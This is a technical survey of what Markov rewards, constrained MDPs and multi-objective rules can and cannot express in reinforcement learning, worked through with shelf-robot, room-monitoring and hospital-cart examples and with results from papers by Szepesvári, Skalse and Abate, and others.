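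With the designed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward, they learned more slowly and ended up slightly short of a perfect match, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour. The comparison is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the designed reward already contains detailed knowledge of the right policies. Still, it shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn from a reward computed to satisfy a list of constraints.

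### Does a better description of the state solve the problem?

A natural reply is that the shelf robot's state is incomplete. The shelf alone is enough to predict where the robot goes next, but not to judge whether it has just done what the owner wants. If the state also includes the robot's last action, a Markov reward can be 1 whenever the new box differs in colour from the last one, and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, ab and ba then have an expected return of 9, while aa and bb have 0.

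The new reward also ranks the policies that choose at random. In terms of the earlier probabilities p and q, the expected return is 9(p + q − 2pq). The term pq makes the lines of equal return curve across the original square, which no Markov reward in the original environment could do. Adding the last action is therefore a translation, and the task remains inexpressible in the original environment. (A reward machine can produce the same returns without changing the environment's state, because it keeps the memory in the reward instead.)

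The last action is enough here because the robot always switches shelves, so its last box went to the other shelf. If it sometimes stayed where it was, a reward for alternating colours would encourage it to put both colours on the same shelf. The state would then have to record the last colour at each shelf. For a rule that relates the colours on ten shelves, there are up to 1,024 colour combinations for each robot position, not counting those with empty shelves. "Always move in the same direction" is easier to express. A reward for repeating the last move works in any grid, and the state only has to include one of four directions, or "none" at the start, so a grid of 11 squares has 55 states.

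Enlarging the state also gives the agent new policies. The shelf robot now has six states, because at each shelf the last action may be red, blue or none, and so it has 64 deterministic policies instead of four. Of the four that behave optimally, two correspond to ab and ba, and the other two always start with the same colour, wherever the robot begins. If each run is a working day and the robot always starts with red, the left shelf gets red boxes on some days and blue boxes on others. The robot does what the owner asked each day, but over a week both shelves fill with both colours. To prevent this, the robot would need a memory that lasts from one day to the next, or the designer would have to decide which shelf is red.

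Information added to the state must also be available when the agent is in use. An agent knows its own last action, but other additions are harder to supply. In problems with several objectives, for example, designers sometimes add the total reward so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that the agent still needs this total after training, and suggests that a learned model of the rewards could provide it.

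Enlarging the state lets the designer keep the advantages of Markov rewards. Abel and Ho attribute much of the popularity of these rewards to computation, because they suit dynamic programming and so work with many existing algorithms. An algorithm can sometimes find the right addition to the state. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove let the designer attach rewards to formulas about the past and give an algorithm that builds a suitable larger state. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) studies how to learn a mapping from a non-Markov reward to a Markov one.

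Abel and colleagues chose to keep the environment fixed, partly because rewards that can depend on the whole history are hard to learn. The shelf example already has 2,048 possible histories after ten boxes. Some goals also cannot be expressed however much history the state includes. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so adding history to the state cannot make an unpredictable policy the only optimal one.

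### Learning rewards from behaviour and preferences

Researchers who infer rewards from an expert's behaviour also ask whether any reward explains it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that one always does if the reward may change from one time step to the next and the objective includes an entropy term. Given any expert policy, one can choose a value function for each time step and calculate rewards that make the policy optimal. Since some reward always fits, finding one is not informative about the expert. The paper therefore looks for the reward function that changes the fewest times. If it never changes, a single fixed reward explains the behaviour. Otherwise, the number of changes indicates how far the behaviour is from having such an explanation.

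This does not conflict with the impossibility of "exclusive or". Experts who follow ab and experts who follow ba each have a simple Markov reward. The impossibility arises only when a single reward must rank both ab and ba above the alternatives. Someone watching one expert cannot tell that the owner would have been equally happy with the colours swapped.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a reward machine instead of a single reward function for experts whose goals depend on the past, such as one patrolling a grid of rooms.

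Comparisons between trajectories carry more information than one expert's behaviour, but they do not guarantee that a suitable reward exists. *RLAF* (2025) uses a finite automaton instead of a human judge to compare pieces of trajectories, and fits a reward function to the comparisons. It proves that the resulting policy is close to optimal for the original goal, even when that goal depends on the past. The proof assumes consistent preferences, enough exploration and "reward expressivity", so it presupposes that the available reward functions can represent the goal. That assumption would fail for the owner's two colours if the learned reward depended only on the current shelf and the current box, however many comparisons the automaton supplied.

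## Can a constrained MDP be rewritten as an ordinary MDP?

Instead of looking for one reward that captures everything, a designer can maximise one reward and set limits on other quantities. A constrained MDP (CMDP) has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an ordinary MDP, but several reward functions R₀, R₁, …, Rₙ, each with its own expected return. The agent has to

maximise J₀(π) subject to J₁(π) ≥ θ₁, …, Jₙ(π) ≥ θₙ,

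where the thresholds θ are numbers that the designer chooses. Limits on costs fit this form too, because keeping an expected cost at or below 0.5 means keeping the expected value of "minus the cost" at or above −0.5.

A CMDP with no thresholds is an ordinary MDP, so any problem that can be written as an MDP can also be written as a CMDP. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) asks whether CMDPs can express anything more, using the example of a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. He concludes that CMDPs cannot in general be turned into MDPs with the same states and actions.

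### One choice and one limit

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and then the episode ends. Action a has reward 1 and cost 1, while action b has reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost must be at most 0.5.

Let p be the probability of choosing a. The expected reward and the expected cost are both p, so the only optimal policy within the limit is to choose a at random with probability 0.5.

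Replacing the limit with a penalty λ for each unit of cost, so that the agent maximises r − λc, does not reproduce the constrained problem. The expected return becomes (1 − λ)p. If λ is below 1, the agent always chooses a and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always chooses b and gets no reward. If λ is exactly 1, every policy scores 0, including those that break the limit. No other Markov reward works either, because any such reward assigns one number to a and one to b. If the numbers differ, the only optimal policy is to always choose the action with the higher number, and if they are equal, all policies tie.

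The same thing happens in tasks that go on forever. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two rooms connected by a hallway. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or go back to the hallway. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

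Suppose each step in the hallway earns 1, each step in room 1 earns λ₁, and each step in room 2 earns λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the hallway, the most it can, and the rewards don't require it to divide the other half between the rooms. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in the room with that weight permanently. If both weights are 1, every policy is optimal.

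CMDPs also differ from ordinary MDPs in that the best action in a state can depend on how often the agent starts there. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state, so the starting frequencies don't matter. Szepesvári gives a CMDP with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the constrained one. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 under both. The average constrained return must be at least 0, so runs that start on the right can offset moves from the left. If the agent starts on the left 75 per cent of the time, it should move in a third of those runs, but if it starts there 60 per cent of the time, it should move in two thirds of them.

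### The linear program

Each expected return is a reward vector times the occupancy measure m, so the CMDP is a linear program:

maximise R₀ · m subject to the flow constraints, m ≥ 0, and Rᵢ · m ≥ θᵢ for each limit.

The flow constraints and m ≥ 0 describe the polytope of all occupancy measures, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, which is why an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Each limit cuts the polytope with a plane, and the cut can create new corners that don't correspond to any deterministic policy. In the example with one choice, the polytope is a line segment from "always b" to "always a". The limit cuts it in the middle, and the new end point corresponds to the coin toss.

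However, with n limits, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári cites from Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. For example, a CMDP with 1,000 states and two limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most two states. This is because, at a corner of the linear program, the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints other than m ≥ 0, which here is one flow constraint for each state plus the n limits. If the policy reaches every state, each state needs at least one action with a non-zero entry, which leaves at most n non-zero entries for additional actions.

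Even so, a designer may not want any randomness. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which makes its decisions hard to explain or reproduce. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, a result Szepesvári takes from Eugene Feinberg, whereas a linear program can do the check if randomized policies are allowed.

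The proof uses a map of N towns joined by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy that brings it home does so along a fixed loop, and a loop of m towns has a return of 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + …, or 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two limits, one lower and one upper, together require a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). Only a loop of N towns meets both, and such a loop visits every town once. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether some deterministic policy meets both limits could therefore also decide whether a map has such a tour, which is an NP-complete problem.

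### The right value but the wrong policy

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to combine the reward and the limits into one function, called the Lagrangian. In the example it is

L(p, λ) = p + λ(0.5 − p).

The agent chooses p to maximize L, and an imaginary opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. For a given λ, L is 0.5λ if the agent always chooses b and 1 − 0.5λ if it always chooses a. The opponent chooses λ = 1 because the larger of these two values is smallest there, where both are 0.5. The highest expected reward within the limit is also 0.5.

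In general, the difference between the two values, called the duality gap, is zero. The value of the game can't be lower than the CMDP's optimum, because a policy that meets the limits never loses anything from the added term. It can't be higher either, by the duality theorem for linear programs. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also bounds the best λ when some policy leaves part of the budget unused. The bound is the optimal reward minus this policy's reward, divided by the unused budget. In the example, "always b" earns 0.5 less than the optimum and leaves 0.5 of the budget unused, so the best λ is at most 1.

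Giving an ordinary learning algorithm the single reward r − λc may not solve the CMDP, even with the best λ. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it will the "scalarization fallacy". Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of the CMDP is also optimal for the combined reward, but the combined reward may have other optimal policies. Since it is an ordinary reward, it always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every solution of the CMDP needs randomness, that deterministic policy either breaks a limit or earns less than the CMDP's optimum, and in the example either can happen.

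Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays all three with equal probability, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can beat her by changing his strategy. In the CMDP, the agent gets 0.5 from every p when λ = 1, but the opponent can then lower L by raising λ if p = 0.7, or by setting λ to 0 if p = 0.3. L stays the same for every λ only at p = 0.5.

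The shortcut does work when the combined reward has only one optimal policy, since that policy must also solve the CMDP. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) add that it comes close to working when a threshold is near the highest or lowest value any policy can reach. If the cost limit in the example were 0.01, any λ above 1 would lead to "always b", which earns only 0.01 less than the optimum.

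Many methods adjust λ during training, raising it when the agent breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. The policy may then never settle. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, so its final behaviour depended on when training stopped. Szepesvári found the same pattern in a simulation with one state, two actions and a threshold of 0.5. Whichever of λ and the policy changed more slowly settled, while the other kept oscillating. He notes that most papers that update the two at different speeds make λ the slower one.

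Better optimisation methods can prevent this. ReLOAD updates both the policy and λ using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Ding and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges under a related method, and under one that adds an entropy term for the policy and a quadratic term for λ. All of these methods still solve a two-player game, not an MDP with a fixed reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) gives another version of the game, in which the opponent has only a finite number of choices. The designer first turns the objective into one more limit, an expected reward of at least δ, and searches for the largest δ that some policy can meet along with the other limits. The opponent picks one limit for the whole run, and the agent's score is the amount by which it clears that limit.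 In the example with δ = 0.5, the two scores are p − 0.5 and 0.5 − p, so the best score the agent can guarantee is 0, which it can do only by tossing the coin.

The solution of a CMDP can be unstable in another way. If b earned 1, as a does, every policy with p up to 0.5 would be optimal, and the slightest change in either reward would move the optimum to p = 0 or p = 0.5. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) points out that this is a problem for methods that use an outer loop to fit rewards or limits to human preferences or expert behaviour, because those methods usually need the optimum to change smoothly. The paper therefore works with the policy that a particular training algorithm returns instead of the exact optimum.

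### Ranking the policies that break the limit

A CMDP specifies the best policy but doesn't rank the policies that break a limit. Skalse and Abate complete the ranking with an objective they call ConSat, which uses a reward R₁ with a threshold c and a reward R₂ to maximise. A policy passes if J₁ is at least c. ConSat ranks every passing policy above every failing one, and ranks passing policies by J₂ and failing policies by J₁.

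This ordering depends on only two numbers, x = J₁(π) and y = J₂(π). One function that produces it is

U(x, y) = x − c if x < c, and eʸ if x ≥ c.

U is negative for every policy that fails and positive for every policy that passes, because eʸ is always positive. It increases with R₁ among policies that fail and with R₂ among policies that pass. In the example, R₁ is minus the cost, c is −0.5 and R₂ is the reward.

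| Probability of a | Expected reward | Expected cost | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

A Markov reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level as p increases, so it cannot produce this ordering. ConSat can produce every ordering that a Markov reward can, because if R₁ is 0 everywhere and c is 0, all policies satisfy the constraint and R₂ alone ranks them. ConSat is therefore strictly more expressive than Markov reward.

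Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce ConSat outside a few degenerate cases. This follows from their more general theorem that a Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a fixed weighted sum. There is also a short direct argument. Suppose some policies fall below the threshold and others exceed it, and a Markov reward R produces the ConSat ordering. Below the threshold, R must rank policies as R₁ does. If two linear functions rank the points in one solid piece of the polytope the same way, their level sets are parallel and they rank all points the same way, so R is equivalent to R₁. Above the threshold, R must rank policies as R₂ does, so it is also equivalent to R₂. R₁ and R₂ must therefore rank all policies alike.

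That leaves three degenerate cases. If R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, either reproduces the ordering. If no policy reaches the threshold, R₁ is enough, and if every policy reaches it, R₂ is. Skalse and Abate also list as an exception the borderline case where the highest possible J₁ is exactly c. However, policies that reach exactly c meet the threshold, so their order depends on R₂, while R₁ gives them all the same value. R₁ is then enough only if R₂ also gives them equal value.

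### Constraints and "exclusive or"

A constraint can express the shelf robot's task, although no Markov reward can. The owner accepts the policies ab and ba, which put a different colour on each shelf, and rejects aa and bb. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of blue boxes is 0 for aa, 5 for ab and for ba, and 10 for bb.

A single pass/fail threshold on return is not enough because, as before, the returns of ab and ba add up to the same total as those of aa and bb under any reward.

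Two limits do work. If the number of blue boxes has to be at least 5 and at most 5, then ab and ba pass and the other two fail. (In Miura's version, the robot always starts at the same shelf and the limits are 2 and 8.)

ConSat needs only one threshold, because it also maximises a second reward. Red and blue boxes always add up to 10, so "at most 5 blue" is the same as "at least 5 red". Suppose the robot must maximise the number of blue boxes while placing at least 5 red ones. The policy bb fails the constraint. The other three meet it, and ab and ba tie for first with 5 blue boxes each, since aa has none. The sum identity holds for both colours, but it doesn't prevent this result, because the constraint rules out bb, which has the most blue boxes.

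However, constraints can't always express the owner's preferences about randomised policies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin for the colour of every box. Both shelves then end up with both colours, which the owner doesn't want. But the coin-tossing policy has an occupancy measure exactly halfway between those of ab and ba. Any policy between those two meets every limit that both of them meet, so no set of limits can allow ab and ba but exclude the coin-tossing policy. ConSat can't rank it below both of them either. A reward for alternating colours can distinguish it from ab and ba if the last action is added to the state.

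Miura's theorem states that, given a finite set of good policies and a finite set of bad ones, some set of linear limits passes all the good policies and fails all the bad ones if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of the good ones. The condition is necessary because the region that meets the limits is convex, so if it contains the good policies, it also contains their hull. It is sufficient because a hyperplane can separate any point outside the hull from the hull, which gives one limit for each bad policy. This condition is easier to satisfy than the one for a single limit, which requires that the hulls of the good and bad policies not intersect.

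Deterministic policies satisfy Miura's condition because each is a corner of the polytope, and a corner never lies in the hull of other points. The only exception, a harmless one, occurs when a good policy and a bad one differ only in states the agent never reaches, and so have the same occupancy measure. Several limits can therefore express "always move in the same direction" in a grid. The theorem doesn't guarantee a short list of limits, though. A grid of 11 squares with four moves has 4,194,304 deterministic policies, all but four of them bad, and the proof allows one limit for each bad policy. One limit can often exclude many policies, but Miura gives no algorithm for finding a short list.

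### Which limits can the state keep track of?

All these results apply to the original environment. Adding memory to the state turns some constrained problems into ordinary MDPs, depending on whether the limit applies to every trajectory or to the average over trajectories.

Suppose a courier may use at most two toll-road tokens, whatever happens. If the state includes the number of tokens left, the designer can close the toll road when that number is zero. The result is an ordinary MDP whose state is the old state together with the remaining budget. If the limit applies to a discounted sum of costs, the designer can still add the remaining budget to the state, but must update it after each step by subtracting the cost and dividing the result by the discount factor γ. The budget may then take infinitely many values, so a program may have to round it.

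Instead of making it impossible for the agent to exceed the cost limit, the designer can penalize it for doing so. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has exceeded the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent exceeds the limit, and adapts two common deep learning algorithms, DQN and SAC, to the new problem.

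If the larger environment is finite, a large enough finite penalty ensures that the best policy never exceeds the budget. But the penalty doesn't reproduce the whole ordering of policies, because expected return changes gradually with a policy's probabilities. A policy that exceeds the budget once in a billion runs loses only a billionth of the penalty on average, so it may still rank above a safe policy that earns little reward.

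Under a limit on the expected cost, whether a cost of 1 is acceptable in one run depends on what the agent would have done in other runs, which its history does not record. In the example with one choice, a limit of 0.5 on every run rules out action a, so the agent earns nothing, but a limit of 0.5 on the average lets it incur a cost of 1 in half of its runs. The agent has no history when it makes this choice, so adding the past to the state changes nothing.

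A designer could get around this by including the result of the coin flip in the state, but would first have to solve the CMDP to find the right probability for the coin. Here, the agent would see heads or tails with equal probability, and the reward would favour a on heads and b on tails.

A limit on the probability of overspending combines a budget for each run with a limit on an average. If the state includes the cost so far, the agent can tell whether it has overspent in the current run. But "overspend in at most 5 per cent of runs" limits an average over runs, so the problem with the expanded state is still a CMDP.

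Memory is more useful for limits on long-run averages, because a single long run gives the agent many chances to make up for earlier costs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this in the monitoring task by adding the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ to the state. They first train one policy to act well under every fixed pair of multipliers. When the agent is in use, each multiplier rises while the agent spends too little time in the matching room and falls while it spends too much, so the multipliers serve as a memory of how far behind the agent is. In a simulation, the agent switched between always leaving room 1 and always staying there. Neither policy solves the task alone, but by switching between them the agent spent an average of a third of its time in room 1.

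They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability 1, and that the reward falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks as the multiplier updates get smaller. They also tested a larger task in which an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

Yu and colleagues instead add the total violation so far, z, to the state, and keep one reward function throughout. Each step's reward is the original reward plus Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the new total. Φ is zero while the agent is within the limit, curves upwards once it goes over, and then becomes a straight line. The agent therefore gets a bonus for reducing a violation and a penalty for increasing it, and both are bounded. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total original reward minus Φ of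 the final violation.

The algorithm works without being given the transition probabilities. After T steps, its lost reward and its total violation are each at most on the order of √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier efficient algorithms for the same general class of environments had bounds on the order of T^(2/3). For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound drops from 10,000 to 1,000. The average violation per step goes to zero as the run gets longer, but the agent may still be over the limit at any finite time. The larger MDP therefore approximates the constrained problem but isn't equivalent to it.

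## What do several reward functions add to one?

A constrained goal is one of many ways to combine several rewards. Suppose a designer has k reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ with the same discount factor. Each policy π then has a vector of k expected returns, (J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)), and a multi-objective goal is any rule that ranks policies by these vectors. Skalse and Abate place almost no conditions on the rule. It has to compare every pair of policies, but there need not be a best policy, and a policy may rank below another even if all its returns are higher.

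Markov reward is the special case with a single reward and the rule "higher is better", so several rewards can express everything that one can. How much more they can express depends on the rule.

### When one reward is enough

The simplest rule for combining several rewards is a weighted sum of their expected returns, w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ. A single reward can express this rule, because w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ has exactly this expected return. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward with the same discount factor can rank all policies as a multi-objective goal does only if some weighted sum of the given rewards also ranks them that way.

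The proof starts with two policies that have the same vector of returns. They tie under the goal, so a reward R that reproduces the goal must give them equal returns. In terms of occupancy measures m, if two policies have the same values of R₁ · m, …, Rₖ · m, they must also have the same value of R · m.

Now take a point inside the polytope of occupancy measures. From there, a small enough step in any direction that respects the flow constraints leads to the occupancy measure of another policy. So R · m stays constant in every direction in which all the given returns stay constant. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that is zero wherever k other linear functions are all zero is a weighted sum of those k. Therefore

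J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π) + constant,

and the constant doesn't affect the ranking. (The published proof omits the constant and treats the polytope as if it had no boundary, but the argument needs only one interior point.)

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. In Harsanyi's setting, each member of a group has a utility function over a finite set of outcomes, and the group has its own utility function too. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, reward functions replace the people, trajectories replace the outcomes and policies replace the lotteries.

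Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and a condition that covers every possible lottery over them. An environment may have uncountably many trajectories, and an agent can produce only those lotteries over trajectories that some policy generates. The theorem can fail in such a setting, but it holds here because each return depends on the policy only through the occupancy measure, which is a finite list of numbers.

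Neither theorem requires the weights to be positive. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a reason to allow negative weights. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may reasonably prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

### Worst case, thresholds and strict priority

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to three rules that designers might want to use. MaxMin ranks policies by the lowest of their expected returns. MaxSat sets a threshold for each return and ranks policies by how many thresholds they reach. LexMax ranks policies by the first return, breaks ties by the second, breaks any remaining ties by the third, and so on.

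Suppose a hospital cart makes one trip from the pharmacy, and then the run ends. On route a it delivers ten parcels to ward 1, on route b it delivers ten to ward 2, and on route c it delivers four to each. R₁ counts the parcels for ward 1, and R₂ counts those for ward 2. In the table, MaxSat has a threshold of four parcels for each ward, and LexMax gives ward 1 priority.

| Policy | Ward 1 | Ward 2 | MaxMin score | MaxSat score | LexMax place |
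|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Route b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Route c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Fair coin between a and b | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Under any Markov reward, the return of the coin toss is the average of the returns of a and b, so if a and b tie, the coin toss ties with them. MaxMin gives a and b the same score but gives the coin toss a higher one, so no Markov reward can reproduce its ranking.

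A reward of 1 for route c and 0 for the other two would at least rank the three fixed routes correctly. As the theorem requires, this reward is a weighted sum plus a constant, 5 − (J₁ + J₂)/2. Both weights are negative, so route c scores highest by delivering the fewest parcels in total. If the cart could also stay in the pharmacy, the same formula would give that option the highest score.

MaxMin averages over trips before it takes the minimum, so it ranks the coin toss above route c even though the coin toss leaves one ward with nothing on every trip. A designer who wants both wards to get parcels on each trip has to take the minimum for each trip before averaging, which gives c a score of 4 and the coin toss 0.

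The order of the minimum and the average also affects whether the agent needs memory. Skalse and Abate suggest that MaxMin may require a history-dependent policy, because the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This can happen when the minimum is taken before the average. When the average is taken first, a stationary policy is always enough, because the score depends only on the occupancy measure.

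MaxMin sometimes reduces to one reward. Skalse and Abate name the case where one return is never higher than any of the others, so that it alone determines the ranking, but there are other cases. If R₂ is twice R₁ and J₁ can be positive or negative, then R₂ gives the minimum when J₁ is negative and R₁ gives it when J₁ is positive, but the ranking is the same as under R₁ alone. MaxMin reduces to one reward exactly when every reward needed to calculate the minimum gives the same ranking of policies. As with ConSat, this is because a single Markov reward would have to agree with each of these rewards in the region of the polytope where that reward gives the minimum.

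A single Markov reward generally can't express a MaxSat goal either, but for a simpler reason. With k rewards, MaxSat sorts policies into at most k + 1 levels. The return of a Markov reward changes gradually as one policy is turned into another, so if two policies have different returns, there are infinitely many levels between them. For example, if the cart chooses route a with probability p and route b otherwise, its MaxSat score is 1 for p below 0.4, 2 from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1 above 0.6. A Markov reward can express a MaxSat goal only when, for each threshold, either every policy reaches it or none does. All policies then tie, so a reward of zero everywhere expresses the goal.

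Route c delivers an expected four parcels to each ward. Choosing route a with probability 0.4 and route b with probability 0.6 also delivers an expected four to ward 1, but six to ward 2, so LexMax prefers this mixture to c. If the cart instead takes c but switches to a with a small probability ε, ward 1 gets an expected 4 + 6ε parcels, and LexMax ranks this policy above the mixture however small ε is. A Markov reward that ranks the mixture above c does so by a fixed margin, so for small enough ε it still ranks the mixture above the new policy, contrary to LexMax.

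A very large weight on ward 1 solves this problem for deterministic policies, but not for policies that choose at random. For the three fixed routes, J₁ only has to count twice as much as J₂, which gives a, c and b scores of 20, 12 and 10. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so some weight is always large enough to rank every pair correctly. When policies can choose at random, a weight of 1,000 gives the wrong ranking whenever ε is below about one in 3,000, and a larger weight only moves the error to smaller values of ε.

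LexMax reduces to a single reward only when no later reward can break a tie. Leaving aside rewards under which all policies tie, every reward must then rank the policies either in the same order as the first of them or in the reverse order.

### One reward for every transition

The three rules use only a few rewards each. To find out how much several rewards can express in total, Subramani and colleagues define one reward function for each transition (s, a, s′), equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. A policy's expected return under this function is the expected discounted number of times it makes the transition, which is the matching entry of its occupancy measure. The vector of these returns is therefore the policy's occupancy measure.

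A real-valued function f of the returns can therefore be any real-valued function of the occupancy measure. For stationary policies and γ above 0, it can also be any function of the trajectory probabilities. This is because the occupancy measure determines a stationary policy's action probabilities in every state it reaches, so two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure give every trajectory the same probability.

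So for stationary policies, some function of several returns can express the probability that a temporal-logic formula holds, the reward from a reward machine, or a long-run average. This is not true for history-dependent policies such as the late starter, which has the same occupancy measure as a stationary policy that behaves differently.

A non-linear function of two expected returns can accept ab and ba but exclude a shelf robot that tosses a coin for every box, which no set of limits could do. Suppose one reward counts blue boxes on the left shelf, the other counts blue boxes on the right, and f is the absolute difference between their expected returns. At γ = 0.9, ab and ba each score 5, while aa, bb and the coin tosser all score 0.

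In general, the construction needs |S||A||S| rewards, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. That is eight for the shelves, 484 for a grid of 11 squares with four moves, and ten million for an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions. A designer who knows the transition probabilities needs fewer, because those probabilities determine how each action's total divides among the next states, and the flow constraints fix one more number per state. This leaves |S|(|A| − 1) rewards, or 33 for the grid.

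Even then, the rewards are the same whatever the goal, so they contain no information about it. All the information is in f, which the designer would have to specify over a space with dozens or millions of dimensions. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that so many rewards may be impractical, and propose repeating the comparison with a cap on the number of rewards or a requirement that f be continuous or differentiable.

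Skalse and Abate outline a way to train an agent when f is differentiable. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(J₁, …, Jₖ) is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual returns, where each weight is the rate at which f changes with that return. At any moment the agent is therefore improving an ordinary weighted sum, but the weights change with its policy. This is compatible with their theorem, which rules out only a fixed set of weights. MaxMin has a kink wherever two returns are equal, so they suggest a smoothed version.

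### A ranking that no number can represent

Every function f gives each policy a score, but a multi-objective goal only has to rank the vectors. This matters for LexMax because Subramani and colleagues prove that some lexicographic rankings cannot come from any real-valued score. The hospital cart example shows why.

Suppose some function U gives each policy a real number, with higher numbers for policies that LexMax ranks higher. For every t strictly between 0 and 10, let yₜ be the policy that mixes routes a and b so that ward 1 gets an expected t parcels and ward 2 gets an expected 10 − t. Let xₜ be a worse policy that also uses route c some of the time, with the probabilities adjusted so that ward 1 still gets an expected t parcels but ward 2 gets fewer than under yₜ.

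LexMax prefers yₜ to xₜ, so U(xₜ) is less than U(yₜ), and the open interval between them contains a rational number. If s is less than t, LexMax prefers xₜ to yₛ, because ward 1 comes first. The interval for s therefore lies entirely below the interval for t, so choosing a rational number from each interval gives every t a different one. But the real numbers between 0 and 10, unlike the rational numbers, cannot be put in a list, so they cannot each be matched with a different rational number, and no such function U can exist.

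ConSat avoids this problem because it uses only one of its two returns on each side of the threshold, whereas LexMax needs a whole interval of scores for every value of the first return.

A formalism that ranks vectors of returns can therefore express a goal that no function from policies to real numbers can express. A function from policies to real numbers can also express goals that a ranking of return vectors cannot, so the two formalisms are incomparable. For example, such a function can give different scores to two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, even though their returns are always equal.

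In practice, rounding J₁ removes the impossibility. If the cart's designer rounds J₁ down to a multiple of 0.01 and adds J₂/2,000, the second term is at most 0.005, so it can only break ties in the rounded J₁. The result is a real-valued function of the two returns, although it is still not a Markov reward.

### Planning with strict priorities

A lexicographic goal is hard to represent but easy to optimise. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies MDPs with vector rewards, where expected returns are compared lexicographically. It builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that expected utilities become lexicographically ordered vectors when preferences need not satisfy the continuity axiom.

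Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many components the vectors need. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case where two are enough, which they call "Safety First". In this case, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. The first component is the probability of staying safe, minus 1, and the second is the expected utility, with unsafe outcomes counted as zero.

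When preferences about the future do not depend on past events, the agent can calculate both components step by step. Suppose an event has reward r, and what follows it stays safe with probability q and has a second component v. The event and its future together then have the value

(q − 1, qr + γv),

where γ may depend on the event. A reward of 10 followed by a 10 per cent risk of disaster therefore contributes only 9.

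They also prove that a finite lexicographic MDP, like an ordinary MDP, always has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. The reason is easiest to see when the rewards are separately discounted, because the agent can then keep the actions in each state that are best for the first reward and choose among them by the second. A constrained MDP may have no such policy. For the cart, the lexicographic optimum is route a, whereas MaxMin needs the coin toss. The theorem assumes that all discount factors are below 1, so it does not directly cover "Safety First", where the probability of staying safe is not discounted.

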